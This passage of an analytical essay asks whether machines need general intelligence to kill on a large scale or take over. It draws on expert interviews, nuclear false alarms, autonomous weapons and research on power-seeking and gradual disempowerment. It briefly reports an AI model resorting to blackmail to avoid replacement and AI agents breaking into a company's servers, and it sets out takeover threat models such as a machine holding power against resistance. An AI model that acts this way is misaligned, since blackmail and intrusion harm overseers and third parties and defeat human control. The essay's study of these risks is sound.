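*Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews with 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. Most called AI "narrow" and thought an uprising unlikely, and almost all said that superintelligence belonged more to fiction than to reality. One scientist said that the threats to jobs and to humanity were both "completely untrue, broadly", because existing systems were inflexible and outperformed people only at narrowly defined tasks.

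These interviews are weaker evidence about the future than they seem. The interviewers asked scholars from literature, media and social science, as well as computing, which stories about AI were common or missing. They didn't ask for a probability or a date. Chubb and colleagues also write that the experts disagreed about how likely a superintelligence is, which is hard to reconcile with almost all of them treating it as fiction. The experts did agree that the subject draws attention away from present-day AI.

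That argument is about priorities, so someone could accept that newspapers print too much about robot uprisings and too little about surveillance, and still think an uprising possible. Several interviewees were worried about AI that isn't general. One said "dumb AI" was extremely problematic in the hands of powerful people with questionable motives. Another described *2001: A Space Odyssey* as a story about a software mistake, in which the designers ranked the mission above the lives of the crew. Engineers can make the same mistake when they design a narrow system.

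### Competence without malice

In 2015 a teacher of AI asked the physicist Stephen Hawking about "The Terminator Conversation", the teacher's name for a discussion in which students bring up evil machines. The teacher tells them that software has no motives and that the real danger is complicated code behaving unpredictably in unusual cases. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints Hawking's answer. Hawking agreed that the media misrepresent the issue and said that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". Like an interviewee in *The AI Doc* a decade later, he compared people to ants, which an engineer may flood for a hydroelectric project without hating them.

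Ng was calm partly because he saw no path for the software he wrote "to turn evil". Hawking's answer weakens that reason, because a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal very effectively can do harm without turning evil. But Hawking was talking about superintelligence, so he did not challenge the premise that takeover requires AGI. The danger the teacher described, code that fails in a situation nobody planned for, fits a narrow machine better.

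Hawking also said that experts had no consensus about when human-level AI would arrive, and advised people not to trust anyone who was sure that it would or wouldn't come in their lifetime. He thought that making AI beneficial might take decades, so he wanted the research to start at once. On this reasoning, the time left until AGI matters only relative to the time needed to prepare. If AGI were forty years away and the safety research took thirty, people could wait ten years before starting, but they would have to know both numbers to do so safely.

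Another argument for dismissing the danger would apply even to a very general machine. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) argues that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. Hawking had already given a possible reply, which he credited to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Designers can give an AI almost any goal, but a very intelligent one will probably try to survive and collect resources, because both make it more likely to achieve that goal. LeCun may well be right that machines lack a survival instinct, but they could still behave this way without one.

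The journalist Matthew Yglesias replied to the BBC article in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, published in April 2022. He accepted the distinction between narrow and general AI, and said that nobody expects AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, to declare war on humanity. But he called the remarks about controlling a body "a red herring", because what matters in the films is that Skynet launches nuclear missiles. A computer can obviously fire a missile, he said, so the question is whether one could learn as quickly as Skynet does. He took this possibility seriously because computers had improved very fast before and AI was doing so again.

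Yglesias's main point is that people have to worry about the design of a dangerous AGI before they build it. In *Terminator 2*, the operators become alarmed only after Skynet is running, and by then trying to switch it off starts the war. If he is right, the absence of AGI is a reason to start work, since the work may help only before AGI exists. He still treats AGI as the source of the danger, although his remark that any computer can fire a missile suggests that mass killing, at least, may require much less than AGI.

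### Whether to disown *The Terminator*

People who worry about AI disagree about whether to welcome the comparison with *The Terminator*, and Yglesias was partly taking sides. His article builds on an Effective Altruism Forum post by the pseudonymous writer skluug, who collected examples of people disowning the film. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that films about robots with a deep loathing for humanity had damaged work on AI risk by leading people to dismiss the subject as ridiculous. In a 2018 conversation with Yudkowsky, the podcaster Sam Harris called the idea of spontaneously malicious machines a "cartoon fear".

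Skluug replies that the film and the serious worry share the ideas that AI might one day become more powerful than people and that it might not share their goals. Skluug also points out that Skynet acts in self-defence and never expresses hatred, so Piper and Harris were rejecting a motive that the film doesn't contain. Skluug suspects that many people disown the comparison because they are afraid of sounding crazy. Skluug considers this fundamentally dishonest, even if nobody means to deceive, and also ineffective, because listeners who are told that AI risk isn't like *The Terminator* and then hear about machines exterminating humanity will wonder what they have misunderstood.

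Writers who distance AI risk from *The Terminator* can also distort the scenario they offer instead. The journalist Dylan Matthews argued in an article that an AI disaster would be creepier than the film. He drew partly on a scenario by Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. Christiano later explained that controlling the military was a central example of what he meant, which brings his scenario much closer to the film. He wasn't sure whether the article's contrast with *The Terminator* had caused the misreading or resulted from it.

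Skluug seems right about Skynet's motive. The comparison is less accurate about the odds, because the film shows a fairly even war that humans can win. Skluug accepts this and suggests saying that the real danger is "worse than Terminator". Yglesias raises the more practical problem that most people remember a strong android with a shotgun and have forgotten the computer that started the war. Anyone who uses the comparison has to explain that they mean the offscreen part of the story, which makes it less useful as a shortcut.

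As evidence that films can help, skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that two films about asteroids and a real comet that hit Jupiter helped win support for asteroid defence. Ord doubted that the same success would transfer to other risks. Neither skluug nor Yglesias claims to know how much public awareness matters, so their case for using the film is tentative.

### Generalizing from fictional evidence

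Yudkowsky has a more principled reason for keeping films out of the discussion. According to LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, he first used that phrase in a 2003 talk for the mistake of drawing conclusions about the real world from things invented for a story. Yudkowsky (2007) writes in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, the first response was about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

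Yudkowsky complains that people who mention these films know they are fiction but treat them as if they had happened somewhere else. When someone says, "Suppose we build a very smart AI," the listener asks whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if citing history. Yudkowsky caught himself doing the same when someone used a character from a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants. He objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized that he was arguing about a fictional person's medical condition.

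Bostrom's good-story bias is one way fiction misleads, but Yudkowsky thinks correcting for such biases isn't enough. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30% probability and another 20%, and admit to not knowing the rest, but a novelist has to choose one outcome and fill in all the details. The result is a very specific claim, which needs a lot of evidence before it is worth discussing.

He explains this with bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a claim. Suppose that a detailed scenario like *The Matrix* starts with odds of 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. After 98 bits of evidence, the odds are 1 to 4, and the scenario is a serious possibility. Ten more bits make the odds 256 to 1 in its favour. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the scenario worth considering, and people who start by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* have skipped the step of finding that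 evidence.

Saying that a warning about AI sounds like *The Terminator* gives no evidence against it, just as the film gives no evidence that machines will revolt. The time travel and one-liners are silly, but the screenwriters chose them, and in 1984 they had no special knowledge of how AI would behave in 2030. Yudkowsky touches on this when he mentions "absurdity bias", the tendency to reject an idea because it sounds absurd.

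Anyone who believes that a takeover requires AGI because the machines in films have general intelligence also commits the fallacy, even if they consider themselves skeptical of science fiction.

A more careful sceptic might say that people fear AI only because they have seen too many films. If so, the number of people who fear it is poor evidence that the danger is real. But that wouldn't weaken Hawking's argument, because he gave reasons that someone who had never seen a film could assess.

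Yudkowsky also warns that the opening question can decide a debate, and says that forcing everyone to start by refuting *The Terminator* would be a good way to skew the discussion. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick makes a similar complaint about news coverage. He calls the habit of imagining an AI catastrophe through science fiction the "Skynet fallacy", and says it expresses fear without pointing to realistic policies. But he considers it plausible that AI systems will break out of the environments meant to contain them, and expects that a catastrophe would more probably come from a failure to align AI with what people want than from a malignant machine.

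### How Bengio changed his mind

Bengio was one of the best-known sceptics, and he has described in detail how he stopped being one. In January 2016 he told Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that "our machines are dumb" and that people became afraid when they connected impressive demonstrations with the science fiction they had seen. He said that machines did improve themselves, but very slowly and in very specialized ways. He was more worried about military misuse, manipulative advertising and unemployment. In the 2019 BBC article, he added that there might even be fundamental obstacles to getting much beyond human intelligence.

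In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that he had reviewed Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) before it came out and understood its argument that machines could become dangerous if their behaviour departed from what people intended. The argument didn't change his work, because he thought that human-level AI was "decades to centuries away" and that the programs in his laboratory were too incompetent to threaten anyone.

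When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked. GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better, and he thought its design was probably fundamentally the same, with more computing power and longer training or better data. If so, scale was producing some of the progress that Ng had expected to require significantly different algorithms. By August 2023, Bengio estimated with 90% confidence that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

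His descriptions of the earlier estimate vary a little. He gives it as decades to centuries in one place and 20 to 100 years in another. In a WNYC Studios interview, he says that researchers in general had expected something like ChatGPT in 10 or 20 years and human-level AI in perhaps 50. All of these are much longer than his new estimate.

He also thinks psychology played a part, because researchers want to believe their work is good for society and so readily accept reassuring arguments. He criticizes people who are certain of doom as well as people who ridicule others' views as science fiction, and notes that nuclear power and spaceflight were once science fiction too. In an example he borrows from the physicist Leo Szilard, Enrico Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction about a 10% chance in 1939 and thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility. Szilard thought it was to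 assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Fermi's attitude is sensible when deciding what to publish as established science, but Szilard's is more sensible when deciding what to prepare for.

In a second piece from 2023, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio answers the dismissal point by point. One question is whether anyone could have worked out rules for aircraft safety before the Wright brothers flew. He replies that he used to think this way, but that governments adapt slowly and that some measures, such as licensing, audits and tests for dangerous abilities, don't depend on knowing exactly what a future system will look like. This directly answers Ng's claim that nobody could do anything productive yet.

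Bengio also offers a rough formula for the danger:

risk ≈ P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

A means that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford. B means that someone then deliberately tells such an AI to cause a catastrophe, and C means that someone gives it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D means that existing defences are enough to protect people. The expression in square brackets is the probability that B or C happens, assuming the two are independent.

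A sceptic might give A only 10%, B and C 50% each, and D 90%. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.75%. These numbers are only illustrative, but someone can think superhuman AI is unlikely to come soon, trust the existing defences, and still reach a risk well above zero. Anyone who says there is no danger has to set one of the factors to zero. The dismissal in effect sets A to zero, and "AGI does not exist" can't justify that, because A is about the next ten years.

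The formula covers only AI that outperforms people at a vast array of tasks. Bengio says separately that an AI need not be "completely general" to be a major threat, so by 2023 he had rejected both the premise that danger requires AGI and the assumption that AGI is far off.

Bengio has become more alarmed since. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), he describes recent cybersecurity incidents as a preview of losing control of AI. A week later, he called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). In November he was warning of "huge dangers" (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

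The famous researcher had understood the argument for danger for years but had set it aside almost entirely because of a guess about dates. When that guess changed, he had little else to reassure him. His reasons are more useful than his reputation, since neither his confidence in 2016 nor his later change of mind proves that he was right.

### The sceptical case in 2026

By September 2026, employees of major AI companies had resigned with warnings about threats to human life. Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, told American public radio listeners that fears of AI wiping out humanity were surging and asked how it could happen. General-purpose models were in everyday use, so "AI is narrow" was no longer a convincing answer, and the remaining sceptics have mostly turned to other arguments.

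The most developed version of this argument comes from Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people should stop treating AI as a separate species, a highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent entity. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the three call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

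They are sceptical about what happens after a system becomes capable. They argue that AI will transform society at a pace limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by how fast its abilities improve. For example, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials will still take years unless people find better ways to run them. They criticize both company leaders and some of the industry's harshest critics for assuming that a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles.

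Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, argue instead that a machine that ruins everything in pursuit of a simple request has reached the limits of its generality. A truly general intelligence, in their view, would question an order that led somewhere absurd. They deny that an Anthropic model that resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement was a rogue AI, and they say the same of OpenAI models that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They accept that such systems still pose risks.

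If they are right, a lack of general intelligence is part of the danger, much as it is with Williamson's humanoids, who never question the Prime Directive. But this account of general intelligence is demanding, and perhaps too hopeful. People can reflect carefully on a plan, fully endorse it and still do something terrible. A machine that could question its orders might decide to follow them anyway, or replace them with worse ones.

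The linguist Emily Bender rejects the vocabulary altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that people who speak earnestly of thinking machines rely on their audience's familiarity with science fiction. In her view, chess programs, face recognition and chatbots have little in common apart from the label. This is a good reason to be suspicious of sweeping forecasts, but it also makes sweeping reassurance harder to give, because if the label covers unrelated systems, someone has to examine the dangers of each separately.

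The argument from slow institutions is the most useful of the three for judging the risk of a takeover. A system that could plan a takeover would still have to get money, factories and cooperation from organizations that move slowly and sometimes refuse. The argument applies less well to a deliberate attack. Drug companies wait for clinical trials because the law requires it, and an attacker can ignore the law. Kapoor and colleagues don't take this argument to mean that people are safe. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They consider society's ability to withstand harm the most neglected defence against AI risks, and they want it to become central.

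## Whether machines could kill on a large scale without general intelligence

The necessity claim is that a real takeover or mass killing by machines would require general intelligence, but the two call for very different abilities. Slow institutions might delay a machine that was trying to run the world, but they offer little protection once missiles are in the air. Millions of people can be killed in half an hour, while a takeover would require controlling the survivors for decades as they presumably tried to regain power.

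### Nuclear false alarms

The best evidence on whether machines could kill on a large scale without general intelligence comes from false alarms of nuclear attack. Between 1979 and 1983, warning equipment with no understanding of war repeatedly reported attacks that weren't happening.

American satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and radars then tracked the missile. NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, analysed most of the data and sent its results to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Doubtful signals were common. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, counts 1,544 routine conference calls in 1979, plus 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. When duty officers couldn't rule out a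 threat, they held a threat assessment conference with more senior people, as they did four times in 1979 and 1980. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the display had all the signs of an attack designed to destroy command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, because it came from software that simulated such an attack. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. The software was being used to test NORAD's computers, and nobody could explain or reproduce how it got into the live display.

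Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, the plane without the president aboard. Accounts differ about how long the confusion lasted. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, satellite data had not confirmed the attack after six minutes, and leaders decided not to retaliate. According to another collection from the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. A scientist at a congressional research office later told UPI (2019) that the military's computer network "was going to war" and nearly took the country with it.

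A 46-cent chip caused the next alarms. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 the chip began randomly replacing zeros with twos. At 2:26 a.m., the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. NORAD's staff saw nothing unusual, partly because they had no display of what their own computers were sending. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

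Hart and Goldwater report that officers recognized the error within minutes. The satellites and radars showed no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Three days later, engineers looking for the fault reproduced it, and the crews started their engines again.

One of these alarms woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. His assistant phoned to say that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, and then that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski didn't wake his wife, since he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before he planned to call Carter, the assistant rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the episode to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June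 1980. June seems more likely, because the call came at three in the morning, shortly after the June alarm began, and 2,200 is the kind of number that a chip turning zeros into twos would produce.

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, three weeks after it shot down a South Korean airliner. Its satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had orders to pass such warnings up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL, but he judged this one false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and the ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches. The US National Park Service, which preserves an old missile site,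 repeats the common judgement that Petrov prevented a mistaken nuclear strike. That may be slightly too generous, because his superiors would still have had to believe the warning.

### If the response had been automatic

If both countries had connected these displays directly to their launchers, the United States would have fired within minutes in November 1979 in response to 1,400 imaginary missiles, and Soviet commanders would have had every reason to fire back at a real attack. In June 1980 the result would have depended on the threshold. A computer set to respond to any launch would have fired when two missiles appeared, and one set to wait for a large attack might have fired when the number jumped to 200. Five missiles might have been too few to trigger a Soviet launch in 1983, but designers who feared losing their leaders in a first strike might have set the threshold very low. Any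 of these launches would probably have killed many millions of people, using equipment that only had to read a number and send a signal.

The satellites and radars never both detected an attack in any of these cases, so an automatic system that required them to agree would not have launched. A programmer in 1979 could have written that rule. But waiting for agreement takes time, and Hart and Goldwater point out that missiles from submarines could destroy many of the warning sites and command posts soon after launch. This gives a frightened government a reason to choose a rule that doesn't wait.

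Part of the American response already followed such a rule. Under a standing instruction, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had to alert the bomber crews at any indication of an attack, and he did so even though NORAD had just reported that it saw no missiles. After the June alarms, the command told its officers that, under most conditions, they should compare the two sources of data first.

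People disagree about how dangerous these incidents were. Hart and Goldwater deny that the United States was close to nuclear war in June 1980, because trained people evaluated the data at every step and many more steps lay between starting an engine and dropping a bomb. In 1985 officials from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both could be right, since a bomber could take off prematurely while war was still a long way off. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom the National Security Archive cites, argues that if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, officials might have launched the bombers or done something worse.

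During the 1980s, the Soviet Union partly automated its nuclear launch process with a system called Perimeter. If it lost contact with the country's leaders and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles. The last step still depended on people. No government is known to have given a machine the final decision, so we can't use the false alarms to estimate how likely an automatic nuclear war is. But they do refute the claim that machines need general intelligence to kill on a large scale, since the only thing missing was a connection that engineers could have built.

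### Autonomous weapons

Some conventional weapons already attack without a person approving each target. The Israeli Harpy, in use since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at any radar transmitter it detects. Newer drones use AI mostly for navigation and the final approach, so they can continue when jamming cuts the link to their operator. In June 2025 Ukrainian agents used 117 drones hidden in trucks to attack Russian air bases. Ukraine's security service said some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along planned routes. People had chosen the targets, and the software only had to navigate and recognize an aircraft.

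Getting enough drones is less of an obstacle than it was when *Slaughterbots* came out in 2017. If half the drones missed and the rest killed one person each, killing a million people would take two million drones. Ukraine alone planned to buy about 4.5 million small drones in 2025. Human pilots steer most of these, but adding software that recognizes people is a much smaller project than building general intelligence.

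A deliberate massacre of this kind needs a human organization to supply the motive and the logistics. One could also happen by accident, because every copy of a program can misidentify targets in the same way on the same day. Human supervision may not prevent such mistakes if it is hurried. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery classified a returning British jet as an enemy missile. Its crew had very little time to decide, trusted the computer and killed both airmen. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot unit shot down an American fighter.

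Automated weapons on opposite sides could also trigger each other faster than people could intervene. Something similar happened on American stock markets on 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another's sales and prices collapsed within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, but opposing armies have no shared authority that could pause both sides' weapons.

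However, small drones' batteries run out quickly, and people have to charge, arm and transport them, so a faulty swarm would probably stop unless someone kept supplying it. An accident with drones could kill many people, but an accident that killed millions would more plausibly involve nuclear weapons or start a nuclear war.

### What a machine would need to gain power

Official definitions don't always distinguish a takeover from a mere lack of human control. More than 100 experts worked on the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio chaired, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on a law firm's website, says the report uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside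 of anyone's control". This could happen if systems learned to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, among other things.

The definition doesn't require one general mind, and the abilities in the summary are closer to agency than to breadth of ability. The definition also covers more than takeover, because a system may be outside anyone's control without having much power. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026 arguably escaped control for several days, but they didn't gain power over anything beyond those servers.

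Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, looks at what a system would need in order to gain power deliberately, and sets three conditions:

- **Advanced capability**: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring "significant power in today's world", such as hacking, persuasion, scientific research or military strategy.
- **Agentic planning**: it can "make and execute plans, in pursuit of objectives", using a model of the world.
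- **Strategic awareness**: its model is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

AlphaGo plans its moves, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. A system with strategic awareness could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and would use that prediction in its plans.

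Carlsmith doesn't require AGI, and he counts many smaller systems working together as one advanced system. He seems right that a system wouldn't need every skill, since it could be brilliant at hacking and persuasion but hopeless at law and medicine. It is less clear that it could do without general knowledge. Predicting how people would respond to a refusal to shut down requires knowing a good deal about companies, governments, electricity and human nature, and Carlsmith himself says that the system's model of the world must be broad. His conditions describe something between narrow AI and AGI, with broad knowledge and perhaps only a few outstanding skills. That combination is easier to imagine now than in 2021, because current language models have some knowledge of nearly every subject but perform very unevenly.

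He also deliberately made the three conditions easy to meet, so a system could meet them all and still not be very threatening. In 2021 he estimated a chance of about 5% that power-seeking AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define dangerous AI by its effect. They call a system prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth in a way "at least as impactful as humanity and unstoppable to humanity". Unstoppable means that people couldn't stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to try. The system can be a single program or any collection of automated decision-makers, so this definition doesn't require general intelligence either.

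Critch and Krueger suggest several abilities that might make a system prepotent. It might do science and engineering better than all the world's experts together, manipulate nations into giving up their resources, or copy itself and use up resources faster than people could respond. Outperforming every scientist takes great breadth, and manipulating whole nations takes a deep understanding of people. Only copying looks narrow. They compare a self-copying system to a virus, which can kill a much more intelligent animal because it only has to get past the immune system.

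The comparison with disease shows that a killer doesn't have to be cleverer than its victims, but people have defences besides their immune systems. They can isolate the sick, develop vaccines and move away, and even the Black Death left most Europeans alive. A virus also gets the materials for its copies from its host, whereas a machine would need metal, computer chips and electricity. Nobody has built a machine that can make complete copies of itself from raw materials. Computer worms copy themselves very quickly, but only on machines that people can disconnect.

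Prepotence, unlike takeover, also does not require machines to govern anyone. A swarm of replicating machines could leave humanity with no future. Critch and Krueger expect most prepotent systems to be fatal unless people take great care, because humans need a very particular mixture of air, water, temperature and food, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. They did not think the AI systems of 2020 posed an existential risk.

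### Losing control without a seizure of power

Some researchers think AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe without ever trying to gain power. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that existing AI can make such a catastrophe more likely, through causes that "do not presuppose hypothetical future AI capabilities". They use the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which is something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without necessarily being one. The usual example is a war between great powers, because it might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

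A race for better AI between the United States and China could make both countries careless about safety, encourage them to invest in autonomous weapons and raise the chance of war. A government in such a race would also be less willing to accept a warning system that waits until satellites and radars agree. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that AI surveillance gives states more power over citizens, and that technology companies have become hard for states to regulate. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site.

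This argument doesn't depend on general intelligence, but its conclusion is modest. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer it as a hypothesis, and in their account people would still start the war. They also deliberately leave out most of the ways AI could reduce existential risk, so they can't say whether AI increases it overall.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, caused by an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one. The second results from "the build-up of a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time", which weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. For example, fake videos might make people distrust elections, cyberattacks might damage hospitals and banks, and automation might put many people out of work. A drought or regional war that society could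 once have survived might then destroy it.

No single system in this scenario has to have general intelligence, or even goals. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as "not caused by a single agent leading to a single defining event". The hardest part to establish is that the collapse would be permanent. Societies have recovered from plagues and world wars, and Kasirzadeh leaves the task of locating the critical threshold to later work. Without at least a rough threshold, it is difficult to tell an accumulating catastrophe from a bad decade from which society would recover.

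*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that could happen during an economic boom. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy and consumer spending about 70%, so companies need people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI became cheaper and better at nearly every job, these institutions could do well without most of the population, and people would lose the influence that came from being useful.

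People might try to protect themselves by voting for laws against replacing human workers. But companies that profit from AI could use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, and countries or firms that limited their use of AI could fall behind those that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people live comfortably but decide very little, from a severe one, in which AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford to live.

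Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment "without any coordinated power-seeking", which requires neither a hostile mind nor a single system with general intelligence. But it needs machines that can replace people "in almost all societal functions". Earlier machines took over particular tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other jobs, whereas AI would have to leave workers no other jobs to take. This apparently gentle scenario therefore requires a wider range of abilities, spread over many systems, than a nuclear war does.

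*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, points out that such scenarios tend to assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The assumption matters most to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. If AI stopped improving after it had taken half of all jobs, people would still do the other half and could use that work to bargain. Kasirzadeh's argument seems to depend on the assumption less, because even mediocre systems can do damage that adds up.

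### Whether keeping control takes a general mind

The best argument that general intelligence is necessary is that people fight back. Carlsmith makes much of this argument, although he doesn't treat AGI as a requirement. He points out that a melted nuclear reactor is hard to clean up but doesn't try to prevent the cleanup. Similarly, an AI system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist being stopped. He therefore finds it hard to see why people wouldn't notice and correct the problem before it became an existential catastrophe.

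NORAD's response to the false alarms supports him. Engineers added a display of outgoing messages, changed the format of the test message and built a separate site for testing software, at a total cost of more than $16 million, according to GAO. The faulty chip couldn't adapt to any of this. A machine holding power against a whole population would face millions of people deliberately making changes like these. They might cut cables, refuse to work, forge orders, hide weapons or pretend to cooperate for years. The machine would also have to keep its power stations and chip factories running, or find people to do it. A system with a fixed set of skills would eventually meet a problem those skills didn't cover, and it would have to keep solving such problems to stay in power.

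The necessary skills could be spread across several machines, much as a government divides the work of running a country among thousands of specialists, none of whom could do it alone. One AI system might command drones, another manage the electricity supply and another write propaganda. This is a good reason to reject the idea that a takeover needs a single mind like Skynet's, but a weaker reason to think that narrow abilities are enough, because a group of systems that can fight, repair, plan and persuade has general abilities as a whole. Carlsmith's preferred definition of human-level AI would include such a group, because it requires machines to do roughly any task better and more cheaply than people but doesn't require one machine to do them all.

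The specialized programs would also have to cooperate. Governments use laws, salaries and commanders to get people to cooperate, and still find it difficult. A program that coordinated the others would need to understand something about each one's work, so it would need much of the breadth that the specialized programs were supposed to make unnecessary.

Human institutions could instead supply the general intelligence that a narrow system lacks. A bank might keep using an investment program that its directors no longer understood, because a competitor would gain if it stopped. A government might be unable to pay pensions without its software. Engineers, lawyers and managers would use their own general intelligence to maintain and defend the system, so it would not need a plan for dealing with resistance. The argument that people would fight back holds only if they can identify an enemy and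 would benefit from removing it, and neither may be true in this case.

But control of this kind seems reversible as long as people do the work, because they can change a system they maintain, even if slowly and expensively. Institutions have abandoned many harmful practices that once seemed indispensable. Control becomes much harder to reverse when machines can also do the maintenance, management and defence, and machines that can do all of this collectively have general abilities. Machines therefore do not need general intelligence to kill on a large scale, but they probably do need it to keep control for long against determined resistance, provided that "general intelligence" can mean the combined abilities of many systems.

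The ratings in this table are judgements based on the arguments above.

| Route | Possible result | What the machines must do | Generality needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning system connected to nuclear launchers | Mass death | Read a signal and send a command | None |
| Autonomous weapons that people misuse or that fail together | Mass death, most plausibly through deliberate use or a wider war | Navigate, recognize targets and attack | None: narrow skills are enough |
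| AI as a risk factor, as in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | A higher chance of nuclear war or another existential catastrophe | Tasks that existing systems already do, such as surveillance | None |
| Accumulating disruptions, as in Kasirzadeh | Collapse, if society can't recover | Cause damage in many different areas | Little in any one system |
| Machines that copy themselves too fast to stop, as in Critch and Krueger | Extinction, without anyone governing | Gather materials and energy, and reproduce | Little in principle, but no such machine exists |
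| Deliberate seizure of power, as in Carlsmith | Takeover, if people can't reverse it | Plan, understand power and excel at a few important tasks | Broad knowledge, though perhaps less than AGI |
| Gradual disempowerment, as in Kulveit and colleagues | Permanent loss of human influence | Replace people in nearly every kind of work | Very high in total, but spread over many systems |
| Holding power for decades against resistance | Lasting takeover | Handle sabotage, politics, repairs and new problems | AGI, or a group of systems with equivalent abilities |

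## What studies find about films, videos and public beliefs

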